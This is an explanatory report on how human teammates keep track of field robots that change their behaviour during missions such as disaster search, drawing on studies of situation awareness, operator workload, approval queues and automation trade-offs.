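# Keeping human teammates aware of robots that adapt during a mission

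## Robots that change their behaviour in the field, and what their teammates need to know

A human-robot team is a group of people and robots that share a mission and depend on one another's work to finish it. Such teams search disaster sites, inspect mines and harvest fruit. The robots have some autonomy, meaning they can choose and carry out actions without a person directing each one. This allows one person to work with several robots, or to do other work while a robot operates. It also allows a robot's behaviour to change during a mission without anyone ordering the change.

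Suppose four rescuers and three ground robots are searching a collapsed apartment building. One rescuer, the operator, is responsible for the robots. A second leads the search and assigns areas. The other two, a searcher and a medic, work inside, entering rooms after the robots have crossed them. Twenty minutes in, one robot slips on a tilted slab covered in wet plaster dust. It recovers, and from then on it avoids slopes and takes longer routes. It reaches the next stairwell four minutes later than the leader planned, and from the other side. The robot is not broken, and avoiding slopes may well be sensible. But the leader's schedule is now wrong, the medic has put down a stretcher in a corridor the robot has started to use, and the operator, busy with the other two robots, sees only that this one is late.

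An on-line adaptation is a change in a robot's behaviour that happens during a mission rather than between missions. There is often no time during a mission to test the new behaviour or brief the team on it, as there would be between missions. The time available depends on the operational tempo, which is how fast events and decisions follow one another. For *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams*, Senaratne, Tian and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 people who regularly work with robots. Interviewees who had run both fruit inspections and search-and-rescue exercises said that inspections left room for delays but rescue missions did not, so they had to know more about what was going on during a rescue.

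### Situation awareness

The rescuers don't have enough situation awareness. The human-factors researcher Mica Endsley defined it in 1988 as perceiving what matters in a situation, understanding what it means, and projecting what will happen next. Senaratne and colleagues apply these three levels to people who work with robots, and the example of the collapsed building shows why it helps to distinguish the levels.

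Perception is the operator seeing on the map that the robot has left the direct route. Comprehension is understanding that it left because it now avoids slopes. An operator who sees the detour without understanding it might blame the detour on a failing motor and send the searcher to fetch a robot that works. Projection is knowing that the robot will also go around the next ramp, and so will come through the medic's corridor in about a minute. This requires a mental model, an idea of how the robot behaves that is good enough to predict what it will do. The slip has just made the operator's mental model out of date, and the map doesn't show when that happened.

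What each teammate needs to know about the robot depends on their role and the situation. A medic, for example, needs to know only where the robot will be in the next minute.

### Four kinds of on-line adaptation

The rescuers can see only that the robot has started avoiding slopes. At least four changes could cause this, and what the rescuers should expect next depends on which one happened.

A robot may switch between known behaviours, say from a direct search pattern to a cautious one, both of which the team has seen in training. Santos and Tumer (2026), in *Multi-Objective Adaptation After Deployment*, describe robots that carry a stored set of policies. A policy is the rule by which a robot chooses actions from what it senses, and each one makes a different trade-off, for instance between speed and safety. When the mission's priorities change, the robot can select another policy from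 the set. Teammates who know which behaviour is active can predict the robot about as well as before, but they cannot easily predict when it will switch or whether it will switch back. Santos and Tumer also point out that damage or new terrain can change which stored policies work well, so a policy that looked inferior before the mission may become the best one available, even though the team may hardly have practised with it.

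The second possibility is that the robot has tuned a parameter, so it behaves in the same way as before but to a different degree. *Terrain-Adaptive Grouser Wheel for Optimal Planetary Exploration* (2026) describes a simple physical example, a wheel that adjusts the height of its ground-gripping ridges (grousers) using only measured slip, with no information about the type of terrain. In all 25 trials on each terrain, the wheel settled on a height, but not consistently the one with the least slip. The time it took varied, and grass needed a new setting after the initial tuning. An observer could therefore know exactly how the mechanism works and still be unable to predict the height it would settle on. In the collapsed building, the robot might have lowered the steepest slope it accepts from 25 degrees to 15. The rescuers can still predict what it will do on a level floor or in front of a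 40-degree slab, but they will be wrong about slopes between 15 and 25 degrees, which are common in a collapsed building.

A change in the level of autonomy creates a different uncertainty, about whether the person or the robot will act next. For example, the robot may now stop at every slope for the operator to drive it across, and go the long way round when the operator does not take over. Two of the people whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed had worked with a simulated search-and-rescue robot that had three levels of autonomy, from full remote control to full autonomy. Either the operator or the robot could change the level. Interviewees mostly found that a robot with less autonomy demanded more awareness from them. With this robot, more autonomy sometimes demanded more awareness, because the operator had to notice each switch and judge whether it was a good one. One of the two described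 having to "fight for control", switching back and forth between the levels. This evidence comes from only two people and a simulator, but the difficulty is plausible.

Finally, the robot may have updated a learned policy, and here prediction is hardest. The closest real match to the rescue robot is a four-legged machine that Bricarello, Soares and colleagues (2026), in *Experience-Driven Continual Learning of Terrain Traversability for Quadruped Robots*, taught to judge ground from its own footsteps. Each time a foot lands and lifts, the robot measures five things, among them how far the foot slid and how much energy the step took. It pairs those measurements with what its camera saw at that spot before the foot came down. From these pairs a small neural network learns to predict, from the camera image alone, how the ground ahead will behave. For each patch of ground the predictions then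 go into one score:

score = Σ w (μ − 0.15 σ) / Σ w

Here μ is the predicted quality of the ground on one of the five measures, σ is the network's uncertainty about that prediction, and w is that measure's weight. The robot limits the result to between 0 and 1, and a route planner favours high-scoring ground.

The formula shows how the last kind of adaptation differs from parameter tuning. Somebody who raises the weight on foot slip changes w and can describe the change in one sentence. When the network updates, μ and σ change for every patch of ground that resembles where the robot has recently stepped, which can't be summarised so briefly. (Strictly, only the predictor learns, not the whole policy, but the planner works from its scores, so the rule that leads from camera image to route changes too.) The rescuers think their robot has started to avoid slopes. If it learns this way, it may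 have started to avoid ground that looks like wet plaster dust, which covers many of the slopes in the building and some of the level floors. In that case, their explanation will seem correct until the robot avoids an empty, flat room.

One experience can change how a robot treats a whole type of terrain. In outdoor tests by de Miguel, Beltrán and colleagues (2025), in *I Move Therefore I Learn*, a robot that had only driven on a paved path treated only the path as passable. Once it had crossed some grass, it treated grass as passable too. Three robots with different histories could therefore classify the same room differently. Adaptation can also change how a robot drives. *Online Adaptation of Terrain-Aware Dynamics for Planning in Unstructured Environments* (2025) distinguishes adjusting the costs a robot assigns to terrain, which mainly affects where it goes, from adjusting its model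 of how commands turn into motion, which affects both where it goes and how it drives. The first matters most to the leader, who plans by the map, while the medic, standing two metres from the robot, has more reason to care about the second.

### Oversight and awareness

Oversight is the human effort spent on directing, approving or correcting a robot. It can exist without awareness, and awareness without it, though the two often occur together and are easy to confuse. The medic who knows that the robot now avoids slopes, but has no say in the change, is aware without overseeing anything. An operator who taps "accept" on a message without taking it in has overseen the change but still doesn't know what it was.

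A team can involve a person in a robot's change of behaviour in three ways. With approval, the robot keeps its old behaviour until somebody consents to the new one. With veto, the robot announces the change and goes ahead unless somebody stops it within a set time. With notice, it makes the change and reports it. The three differ in practice when the operator is busy or the radio link is down and nobody responds. Under approval, the robot keeps climbing the kind of slope it has just slipped on. Under veto, it makes the change, although perhaps nobody had a real chance to stop it. Under notice, the report arrives late or never. Some teams may face this often. Daniels (2026), in *AI and autonomy in contested operations*, advises the US military to presume that most of its future operations will have poor connectivity or none.

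People who use adapting robots want them to need little oversight, since the robots are meant to save human time. In Modern War Institute's *Networked for War*, Jorge Rivero, a retired Marine bomb-disposal technician, describes how slow remote control can be. On one mission in Afghanistan in 2013, he spent nearly forty minutes inching a robot down a shallow ravine. He stopped every few metres to compare four grainy camera feeds while the rest of his team sat exposed. But people also want to stay aware of what adapting robots are doing, since they have to plan around them and sometimes stand next to them.

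These demands conflict because directing a robot also keeps people aware of what it is doing. Santos and Tumer recount that when the front right wheel drive of the Mars rover Spirit failed, its operators drove it backwards from then on. The operators knew why the rover was going backwards because they had chosen to drive it that way. A robot that makes such a change by itself saves its team the work of choosing, but the team then has to learn about the change and the reason for it in some other way. Reading reports, for example, also takes time.

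Approval requests would add up quickly on the four-legged robot. Bricarello and colleagues check every update automatically. A new version of the network replaces the old one only if it predicts recent footsteps better and its fit to a reserved set of older footsteps worsens by no more than 0.15 percent. Over five runs through the same recording of 951 usable footsteps, 53 of 80 candidate updates passed, or about one for every ninety footsteps. If each of those had needed approval, the operator would have received ten or eleven requests per run from one robot over a fairly short walk, and the rescue team has three robots.

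It is also unclear what the operator would have done with the requests. The updates were small, reducing error on each new surface by about 1.7 percent on average while the robot was learning it. In a separate simulated test, with five trials for each version, the robot that kept learning walked slightly further than the one that did not (24.5 metres against 23.8) and took slightly fewer of its steps on bad ground (2.8 percent against 3.1). This resembles the rescue robot's detour on a smaller scale, although with so few trials the difference could be chance, and Bricarello and colleagues call the results comparable. No single update in a series like this is worth a rescuer's attention, but their combined effect might be, and a rule that sends every update to a person, or none of them, will not report that effect.

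### Observability, predictability and directability

Designers of human-machine teams often describe three conditions for working with a robot. Observability means teammates can see what the robot is doing and what state it is in. Predictability means they can anticipate its next actions well enough to plan their own. Directability means they can change what it does.

On-line adaptation mainly reduces a robot's predictability. A robot that has started avoiding slopes still appears on the operator's map, and the operator can still send it up a ramp by hand. But a medic can no longer put a stretcher down in a corridor and trust that the corridor will stay clear. Better observability can partly make up for this, since teammates have less to predict when the robot displays its planned route, but it only helps people who have a display and a moment to look at it. Directability only helps people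 who already know that something needs correcting, because an operator who has not noticed the new behaviour will not override it, however good the controls are.

### How far fielded robots adapt in 2026

Most robots now used in the field change very little by themselves. After the June 2026 earthquakes in Venezuela, researchers from Carnegie Mellon University explored collapsed buildings with snake-shaped robots alongside international rescue teams (Carnegie Mellon University, *Snake Robots Support Earthquake Search and Rescue in Venezuela*). People controlled those robots remotely, according to *Au Venezuela : des robots serpents fouillent les décombres pour retrouver des survivants* (Gouin-Peyrot, 2026).

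The largest body of experience comes from Ukraine. Its industry delivered 15,000 ground robots to front-line units in 2025, up from 2,000 the year before, according to the Modern War Institute. Recorded missions rose from 7,511 in January 2026 to 19,940 in July, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine uses new unspooling ground drones for dangerous frontline wire work*. The robots carry supplies, evacuate the wounded, lay and clear mines, and fight. People still drive most of them, according to RAND's *Robots Just Captured a Russian Position in Ukraine* (2026), and what autonomy they have tends to serve specific tasks, such as identifying and highlighting enemy positions. Dave Rowland and Brian Hester, two retired US Army leaders whose analysis Military Times reported in October 2026, also found that most of the vehicles are remotely operated or have only limited autonomy. In December 2024, Ukraine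 sent dozens of ground robots and aerial drones against Russian positions near Lyptsi, and the vehicles in that assault depended on human operators too, according to Ryan's *Robotic Ground Combat and Future War* (2026).

Santos and Tumer write that robots in high-stakes places such as the Moon also rely heavily on human intervention. They see promise in world models, learned simulations in which a robot could try out a changed behaviour before using it, but consider them not yet reliable enough for teams of robots adapting in rough, unfamiliar environments. The learning robots described above learned in laboratories and short outdoor trials.

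However, remote control has limits that favour more autonomy. It needs a constant link, and according to RAND, jamming, weather and terrain can break a radio link, while blasts, shrapnel and the length of the cable can break a fibre-optic one. A brigade also cannot field large numbers of robots if each one needs a soldier to control it continuously, which is why Rowland and Hester expect soldiers to move from operating single machines to supervising several at once.

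## The attention that supervising adaptation costs

One person can supervise several robots only if each can work unattended for a while, and every change that waits for approval shortens that time. The operator in the collapsed building has three robots, and a short calculation shows roughly how much the robots can adapt before the operator falls behind.

### Neglect time, interaction time and fan-out

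A robot's neglect time is how long it keeps working acceptably without anyone attending to it. Olsen and Goodrich used it as a measure of autonomy in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions*. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to get the robot working acceptably again, including the time to find out what is wrong, decide what to do and give the command. What counts as acceptable depends on the mission. Standing still for a minute may be acceptable in an orchard but not in a building where people are trapped, so the same robot has a shorter neglect time when the operational tempo is higher.

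Suppose a robot works for 100 seconds and then needs the operator for 20. During those 100 seconds the operator can give 20 seconds each to five other robots, which makes six in all. This number is the fan-out, another of Olsen and Goodrich's measures. Olsen and Wood, in *Fan-out*, describe how to measure it. In terms of the two times above, the formula is:

fan-out = (neglect time + interaction time) / interaction time = neglect time / interaction time + 1

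The extra one is the robot that the operator is attending to at the moment.

Suppose the same robot could have worked for ten minutes without help if it had not needed permission to adapt. Its fan-out would have been 31. Asking for approval every two minutes reduces that to six, although the robot is just as capable. When robots need approval to adapt, the more often they adapt, the fewer of them one person can run, which defeats much of the purpose of making them autonomous.

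### A queue of approvals

Even six is too high, because it assumes that each robot needs the operator just as the operator finishes with the previous one. In practice, two robots may slip on the same plaster dust within seconds of each other, and one has to wait.

Queueing theory gives an estimate of the wait. Say each robot requests approval once every two minutes on average, and each approval takes the operator 20 seconds on average. Three robots then take up half of the operator's time. If requests arrive at random, and approval times follow an exponential distribution (many short ones and a few long ones), the average wait before the operator starts on a request is

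wait = interaction time × u / (1 − u)

where u is the share of time for which the operator is busy. The last column of the table shows what happens if the robots send notices instead, and each notice takes two seconds to read.

| Robots | Operator's time spent on approvals | Average wait for approval | Operator's time spent on notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17% | 4 seconds | 2% |
| 3 | 50% | 20 seconds | 5% |
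| 4 | 67% | 40 seconds | 7% |
| 5 | 83% | 100 seconds | 8% |
| 6 | 100% | grows without limit | 10% |

Going from three robots to five multiplies the wait by five, because the operator has so little spare time left to clear a backlog. In 100 seconds, a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 50 metres, still using the behaviour that made it slip. The operator would probably also be making worse decisions by then. Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, cite several earlier studies in which performance dropped significantly once operators were busy for more than 70 percent of the time. Five robots keep the operator busier than that, even without counting time spent looking at camera feeds or speaking to the search leader.

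These waits depend heavily on the model's assumptions. If every approval took exactly 20 seconds, the waits would halve. If requests also came at regular, staggered intervals, no request would have to wait with up to six robots. The model also assumes that a robot keeps making requests while an earlier one is pending. If it made no new request until the earlier one was answered, the average wait with five robots would be about 20 seconds instead of 100, but the robots would make about 14 percent fewer changes.

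Other departures from the model make things worse. Robots in the same building meet the same surfaces, so their requests will tend to come in bunches. A second operator would help, but might not halve the load. In *Designing for Robust and Effective Teamwork in Human-Agent Teams*, Gao, Cummings and Solovey had each of ten three-person teams control nine simulated vehicles, three per operator. New tasks arrived either every 30 seconds or in two bunches. Teams in which each operator had a single specialised job were faster overall, but bunching disrupted their work more than it did in teams where everybody could do every job. In the more flexible teams, operators often sent two vehicles to the same place and had to sort out by text message who would take it.

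Notices take up much less of the operator's time than approval requests. Thirty robots sending notices would take up as much of it as three robots requesting approval. A robot also doesn't have to wait for anybody to read a notice, so a delay only leaves what the operator knows about the robot a little out of date.

A veto can take as much of the operator's attention as approval does. Suppose each robot goes ahead after 30 seconds unless the operator objects, and the operator studies every announcement in turn for the same 20 seconds. The 30 seconds run out before the operator has started on about 24 percent of the changes with three robots, and about 65 percent with five. The robots no longer lose time waiting for approval, but with five robots the operator has no real say in most of the changes.

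### When the operator has not noticed

So far the operator has known about every request as soon as it arrived. Cummings and Mitchell drop that assumption. They add a waiting time to the bottom of the fan-out formula:

fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1

waiting time = sum of all waits in the queue + sum of all waits caused by lost situation awareness

They also describe a third wait, while the operator is working on the robot's problem, but count it as part of interaction time. The second sum adds up awareness latency, the delay between a robot needing a person's help and the person realising it.

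For the three rescue robots, with a neglect time of 100 seconds, an interaction time of 20 and an average queue of 20, the formula gives 3.5, so three robots are still manageable. If the operator also takes 20 seconds to notice each request, it gives 2.7, and three are too many. With five robots and a queue of 100 seconds, it gives 1.8 even if the operator notices every request immediately. Cummings and Mitchell intend these figures as upper limits, not as forecasts of how many vehicles an operator will manage.

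They tested the formula on 12 people, most of them military officers or cadets, who each supervised four simulated drones on a strike mission. Each person did two half-hour sessions, one with 7 events that required a change of plan and one with 13. Three people worked at each of four levels of automation. At the lowest level, a table listed what each drone had to do and when. The second level showed the same information as a timeline, and the third added suggestions for spreading out busy periods. At the highest level, the drones armed and fired their weapons by themselves unless the operator vetoed this within 30 seconds.

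When operators did not notice that a drone needed attention, it waited 264 seconds on average, compared with 35 seconds in a queue and 82 seconds while the operator worked on its problem. Unnoticed needs made up 63 percent of all waiting in the quieter session and 72 percent in the busier one. Including the waits cut the estimated number of drones one operator could manage by between 36 and 67 percent. The smallest cut was at the level with the veto, so even there people missed things that needed their attention.

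Three people per level is very few, and the measure of lost awareness is rough. Cummings and Mitchell counted an operator as unaware when a drone needed attention and the operator was not engaged in any task. That would have included someone who was studying the screen and thinking, and it might have missed someone who was busy with one drone and oblivious to another. But lost awareness accounted for more than seven times as much waiting as queueing did. It would take a large error to reverse that, so faster approvals would not reduce most of this waiting.

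### What happened when people supervised several robots

In *A Predictive Model for Human-Unmanned Vehicle Systems*, Crandall, Cummings and Nehme asked 64 people to use unmanned vehicles to collect objects from a simulated building. Each person did this with two, four, six and eight vehicles, and had eight minutes each time. The building then blew up, destroying any vehicles still inside. People collected more objects with each increase up to six vehicles, but no clearly greater number with eight. They also lost more vehicles with four than with two, and more again with six.

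For half of the participants, idle vehicles chose their own next destination and set off after 15 seconds unless the operator overrode them. This feature alone made no statistically clear difference. Operators who also had a tool that helped with a map-reading task collected more objects than those who had neither, but did not lose significantly fewer vehicles. Crandall and colleagues had expected the self-directed vehicles to reduce losses in small teams, but losses were slightly higher, possibly by chance. They suggest as a possible explanation that operators trusted the vehicles too much.

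There is less evidence from real robots. In *Human-Robot Team Performance Compared to Full Robot Autonomy* (Robinson, Williams and colleagues, 2022), two expert operators ran search missions modelled on a US defence agency's underground robotics competition. The researchers first reviewed four hour-long runs in caves, in which operators had steered robots by hand for less than nine minutes in total. They then staged twelve half-hour missions on an outdoor course, each with three or four ground robots and 16 hidden objects. The operator could direct the robots at any time in six of the missions, while in the other six the robots explored by themselves and the operator only confirmed what they found.

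The robots found 90 of 96 objects when an operator directed them. Without direction they found 81, including two that the operator confirmed after time ran out. The directed teams also covered about 11 percent more ground. Safety observers counted two incidents in the directed missions and three in the others, too few to compare.

Most of the difference in objects found came from one pair of missions, in which the directed team found 14 and the autonomous team found 7. The autonomous robots had trouble with some narrow gaps and never properly searched the areas beyond them. The operator thought that briefly driving the robots manually or setting a couple of waypoints would have been enough. In three of the other pairs, both teams found the same number of objects within the time limit. The operator usually added little but made a large difference once, which supports having somebody available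 to help much more than it supports having them approve everything.

Operators also rated the missions in which they directed the robots as significantly more demanding. In those missions they took 1 minute 43 seconds on average to look at something a robot had detected, compared with 1 minute 8 seconds when they could not intervene. They then took 1 minute 41 seconds to submit it, compared with 31 seconds. That delay would have mattered if the object had been an injured person. Some of it may come from the order of the missions, since each operator did the directed one first and already knew the course by the second. But one operator also said that "as soon as you have to grab the joystick, you can't do anything else".

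An older experiment compared different amounts of human help more directly. In *Coordinated Multiagent Teams and Sliding Autonomy for Large-Scale Assembly*, Sellner, Heger and colleagues had three robots join beams into a square frame. Working alone, the robots completed a side 75 percent of the time. When a person controlled everything, they succeeded about 96 percent of the time, but each side took 1.5 to 2 times as long. When a person only helped out, the robots were nearly as fast as they were alone and generally more reliable.

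Human help took two forms. In one, the operator watched throughout and could step in at any time. In the other, the operator did something else until the robots requested help. The second saves more attention, but for one of the two operators it was no more reliable than leaving the robots alone. It depends on the robots detecting that they are in trouble, which a robot that has adapted badly may not do. The robots also did not account for how busy the operator was, so they could request help with several tasks at once and then stand waiting.

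### Does supervising keep people aware?

Requiring an operator to approve every change ensures that they hear about it. Without approvals, the operator might save 20 seconds per change but gradually lose track of the robots. This is the main objection to reducing oversight, and some evidence supports it.

In the first of four experiments in *Managing Autonomy in Robot Teams* (Goodrich, McLain and colleagues, 2007), 16 people guided a simulated robot through a maze while solving arithmetic problems. They either drove it directly or set waypoints, and it occasionally got stuck. People who had set waypoints took longer to notice. When a beep and a flashing icon announced that the robot had stopped, the difference disappeared, so people no longer had to drive constantly to notice as quickly. However, the delays were only seconds long, and a stopped robot is among the easiest things to detect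 automatically.

Another of their experiments came closer to on-line adaptation. Eleven people used three simulated robots to catch three opponents, and occasionally had to stop and play Tetris, when they could neither see nor control the robots. In some versions the robots changed behaviour without being told to. They wandered if they had no orders, followed any opponent they met and tried to free themselves when stuck. Teams with these robots tended to finish sooner. The players also learned to use the changes, waiting until one robot began to follow an opponent and then sending another to help. They hadn't approved the changes, but they knew the behaviours and could see on the screen which one was active. Using the changes this way would have been harder if a robot had learned something new during the game. Goodrich and colleagues also warn that unwarranted changes could cancel out the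 benefit.

Being more involved doesn't always make people more aware. In the busier of Cummings and Mitchell's sessions, operators who received scheduling suggestions left more needs unnoticed than those who had only a veto, because they became absorbed in perfecting the schedule and neglected the drones. The veto group's drones also armed and fired by themselves, so those operators had less to miss. An operator with a queue of approvals could easily make the same mistake, considering each request carefully while failing to notice that a robot that has requested nothing is driving into trouble.

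The operators in Robinson and colleagues' study got to know their robots better by watching them, although they couldn't intervene. One said afterwards that the robots were more capable than he had given them credit for. But gaining this awareness took attention. Apart from confirming finds, the operators had little to do except watch, and some of the robots' choices still puzzled them.

Operators who have not been following a robot must also take time to catch up before they can help it, and that time counts towards interaction time. In a second experiment by Sellner and colleagues, 32 people played a video game, then watched a recording of the robots' last few seconds and had to say what had gone wrong. They answered soonest with 5 to 10 seconds of replay, but were most accurate with 20.

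Comparing a 20-second approval with a 2-second notice is therefore a little unfair, because part of the 20 seconds is spent understanding the change. A 2-second notice may be enough to convey "avoiding slopes over 15 degrees", but not an update to a learned policy that affects every surface resembling wet plaster. If understanding each change takes 15 seconds, five robots will take up 63 percent of the operator's time even if the operator doesn't have to approve anything. The robots no longer have to wait, and the operator can choose when to read, but somebody still has to decide which changes are worth 15 seconds.

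### When approval is worth the wait

Approval makes sense for changes that are rare and that the robot cannot undo, such as dropping to a lower floor from which it can't climb back. If each of five robots requests approval for such a change once every 40 minutes, approvals take up about 4 percent of the operator's time. As long as the operator notices each request and has no other tasks queued, the average wait is less than a second.

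The benefit of approval depends on how often the operator prevents a mistake and how much time the mistake would have wasted. Suppose one change in ten is a mistake and the operator catches half of those. If a mistake means a two-minute detour, approval saves an average of 6 seconds per change but takes 20 seconds of the operator's time. If a mistake means losing the robot for the remaining half hour of the search, approval saves an average of 90 seconds per change.

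This only works if the operator is a better judge than the robot, and that is not always true. One of Robinson and colleagues' operators recalled an earlier cave run in which the team took over from the robots because it didn't trust them, then rolled them over and damaged them. Operators will also refuse some good changes.

The robot also needs something safe to do while it waits for permission to change how it moves. It can stop at the edge of a drop, but it can't stop while sliding down a slab, and it may reach the bottom before permission arrives.

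## How people lose track of an autonomous robot, and how the loss is measured

When a robot needs fewer approvals, its operator has more time but fewer occasions to find out what it is doing. The operator can then lose track of the robot because they no longer get practice and feedback, because they watch it too little, or because they watch it but misjudge its state. The right remedy depends on the cause. A more detailed display might help an operator who misreads the robot, but it won't help one who isn't looking.

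### Out of the loop

A person who drives a robot by hand gives a command, sees what happens and adjusts the next command. An operator steering across the tilted slab would have seen the robot slide sideways and learned that wet plaster dust is slippery. An operator who had only set a destination would have missed this unless they were watching the right camera when it happened. Human-factors researchers call the second operator "out of the loop".

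An operator who is out of the loop loses practice as well as information. If the robot later gets stuck on the dust, the operator has to drive it out with no feel for the surface. The operator may also have stopped planning. Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo (2007), in *Adaptive Automation for Human-Robot Teaming in Future Command and Control Systems*, warn that people who receive ready-made decisions may no longer come up with alternatives. An operator who hasn't planned a route all morning may not know that the building has only one other usable stairwell, and so can't judge whether a detour is sensible.

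Leaving people one part of the task may keep them more alert. *Task Partitioning Effects in Semi-Automated Human–Machine System Performance* (2014) reports an experiment with a simulated weapons task. In the partly automated version, a computer found and identified the target, and the pilot decided whether to fire. People responded faster in a monitoring task with this version than with full automation, although full automation left them less to do. This result supports letting the rescue team's operator keep some regular decisions, such as which floor to search next. It gives weaker support for making the operator approve each change to how a robot walks.

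### Complacent monitoring

Complacency means checking a machine less than its reliability justifies. It usually develops because the machine has been working well. If two of the robots have crossed every ramp without trouble for twenty minutes, the operator will naturally look at them less and concentrate on the third.

Parasuraman, Barnes and Cosenzo describe an experiment by Rovira and colleagues in which people had to choose which friendly unit should engage which enemy unit. One computer aid only listed information about the possible pairings, while others recommended what to do and were right either 80 or 60 percent of the time. Correct recommendations made people faster and more accurate. When a recommendation was wrong, accuracy fell sharply, and it fell further with the aid that was right 80 percent of the time. People who had only the list did not have this drop in accuracy. Users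 of the more reliable aid were less prepared for its mistakes, but it was wrong half as often, so it might still have been the better one to have.

Watching a reliable robot less can be reasonable, since robots are made autonomous to save people's attention. The risk depends on how long a problem can go unseen. If the operator checks a robot once a minute, a change that happens at a random moment goes unseen for 30 seconds on average. With a check every five minutes, the average is two and a half minutes, in which a robot moving at half a metre per second covers 75 metres. Some of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed deliberately kept track of how long ago they had last looked at each robot. Others distrusted the robots, watched them more closely than necessary and lost track of the rest of the mission.

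On-line adaptation makes it harder to know how much checking is enough, because the robot's good record comes from its old behaviour. If it has just changed how it assesses the floor, fifty rooms searched without trouble are weak evidence of how it will cope with the next one.

It is also uncertain how much people's monitoring declines in general. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) describes earlier findings on partly automated cars as mixed, although some studies found that drivers looked away from the road much more when the automation was on.

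### Mode confusion

A mode is a state that determines how a robot responds to a situation or a command. A person has mode confusion when they don't know which mode the robot is in or what that mode does. Unlike complacency, mode confusion can occur even when the person is watching the robot.

Suppose the rescue robot has lowered its own level of autonomy and now stops at every slope for the operator to drive it across. The operator sees it standing at the foot of a ramp and assumes it is planning a route, so each waits for the other. A worker in an aircraft factory described the opposite mistake to Senaratne and colleagues. A robot was standing still while it planned its next movement, and the worker thought it was broken and did things that disrupted its work. In a collapsed building, a searcher who made that mistake might reach in to drag the robot aside just as it set off.

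A status light or a word on the screen can prevent some of this confusion if the robot has a few modes and everyone has learned them. These indicators work less well for a robot that has updated a learned policy, because the screen can correctly read "autonomous" before and after the update even though the robot now treats half the floors in the building differently.

### Does more automation lower awareness?

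If this is right, we would expect people to know less about a machine as it does more for them. Researchers disagree about whether that is generally true.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, defend the lumberjack effect, which compares automation to a tree that falls harder the taller it is. In their account, more automation improves performance and reduces people's workload while it works. When it fails, people who had more of it do worse because they have lost situation awareness. According to lecture slides hosted by NASA, the harm is greatest the first time the automation fails. More automation can mean that it does a larger share of one step, or that it takes over later steps, moving from gathering information to deciding and acting.

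Their main evidence is a 2014 meta-analysis of 18 experiments. Few of the experiments reported effect sizes, so the analysts ranked the conditions in each one by amount of automation and by outcome, then calculated how well the two rankings matched. A score of +1 means the rankings match perfectly, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The average was +0.51 for performance while the automation worked, −0.34 for performance after it broke down and −0.29 for situation awareness. The awareness results varied widely: with more automation, awareness fell in five of the 11 experiments that measured it, showed no relationship in four and rose in two.

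Results after a breakdown were much worse, averaging −0.90, in experiments that compared automation that only analysed information with automation that also chose what to do. Only six experiments made that comparison, and not all of them included a breakdown. This comparison matters most for the rescue team because a robot that changes its own behaviour is choosing what to do.

Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, object that the evidence comes mostly from students doing laboratory tasks. Only four of the 18 experiments used participants who weren't students, and one of those gave military personnel a task outside their expertise. Three of the four measured situation awareness, and none found that it depended on the amount of automation. Jamieson and Skraaning accept that the tree comparison may hold for simple tasks that students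 can learn in a few hours, but see little evidence that it holds for complex work.

In *The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*, Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested for these trade-offs in a full simulator of a nuclear power plant, with licensed crews carrying out realistic procedures. The crews' situation awareness rose as the automation did more, and the expected effects on workload and on how crews handled failures did not appear.

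Wickens and colleagues have several objections to this test. The automation guided crews through procedures and never failed. The failure was in a valve in the plant, and good automation might well help people deal with a faulty valve. The awareness questions were about which readings were important, and a well-trained operator may know that without knowing whether a particular valve is open. The crews said they felt more out of the loop with more automation. Each condition also had only eight crews, perhaps too few to detect a difference in how they handled failures. Jamieson and Skraaning stood by their scepticism in their reply, *The Harder They Fall?* (2020), while Wickens and colleagues consider the question open.

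Both sides could be right about the settings they studied. Rescue operators, like the nuclear crews, are trained for their work. But when a robot adapts badly, the automation itself has failed, and the nuclear experiment did not include such failures, so its result offers only limited reassurance. The dispute also leaves out the common case in which a robot hasn't failed but the search leader's plan is still wrong because the robot has started taking a sensible detour.

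### Five gaps between what people know and what they need to know

Asking whether people have more or less awareness assumes that more is better, although the amount they need can change during a mission. All 16 people whom Senaratne and colleagues interviewed said their needs changed in this way. Fourteen said the amount rose when the task was critical or difficult, nine when something was in danger and eight when they had more robots to look after. Five said it fell as the mission went on, because they had learned what to expect. A robot that changes its behaviour twenty minutes into a mission can therefore increase the awareness people need just when they think they need less.

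People can also reduce how much they need to know. Six interviewees did this by slowing robots down or dealing with one thing at a time. One artist ran a large sculpting robot at a quarter of its speed after realising he didn't know enough about what it was doing. In a rescue, the team may not have time for this.

Senaratne and colleagues sort the gaps between actual and required awareness into five kinds. The examples in the middle column come from their interviews.

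| Gap | Interviewees' experience | In the collapsed building |
|---|---|---|
| Excess: the person knows more than the job requires | Nobody gave a specific example | The medic follows the battery level of all three robots |
| Incomplete: the person knows only part of what they need | An operator couldn't tell why a robot kept heading one way, having missed that the area was larger than it looked | The operator sees the detour but not the reason for it |
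| Inaccurate: the person believes something false | Operators forced a slow robot up a rocky slope, where it rolled over and broke the drone on its back | The operator blames the detour on a failing motor |
| Late: the person realises after a delay that the robot needs help | An operator busy with another screen was slow to help two robots pass each other in a narrow tunnel | The operator notices after three minutes that a robot is waiting at a ramp |
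| Lost: the person never realises | Robots drove onto a train track and into a concrete ditch while the operator attended to another robot | The robot is still waiting at the ramp when the search ends |

Different kinds of gap need different responses. An alarm could shorten a delay, but it would not correct the belief that the motor is failing and might even strengthen it.

The most common problem in the interviews was reacting late, which eleven people described. Nine described missing something altogether. These counts probably understate some problems because they depend on what people noticed and remembered. People can't report that a robot needed help if they never found out, and they may not know the consequences of paying too much attention to one robot.

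People may also need more awareness when a robot changes by itself, as was sometimes true for the two interviewees whose simulated robot switched its own autonomy level. Senaratne and colleagues link this to disagreements between the person and the robot about who should be in control. If they are right, the problem might not arise with a robot whose switches people nearly always agreed with.

The sample limits how far these findings apply to a rescue team. Fourteen of the 16 people worked in robotics research or engineering, so they probably understood their robots better than a firefighter or a medic would. Fifteen were men. Four had worked with the same search-and-rescue robots, so when several of them described similar accidents, they may have been describing one event. The study is better evidence that the five gaps occur than of how often they occur.

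### When the automation responded to what people missed

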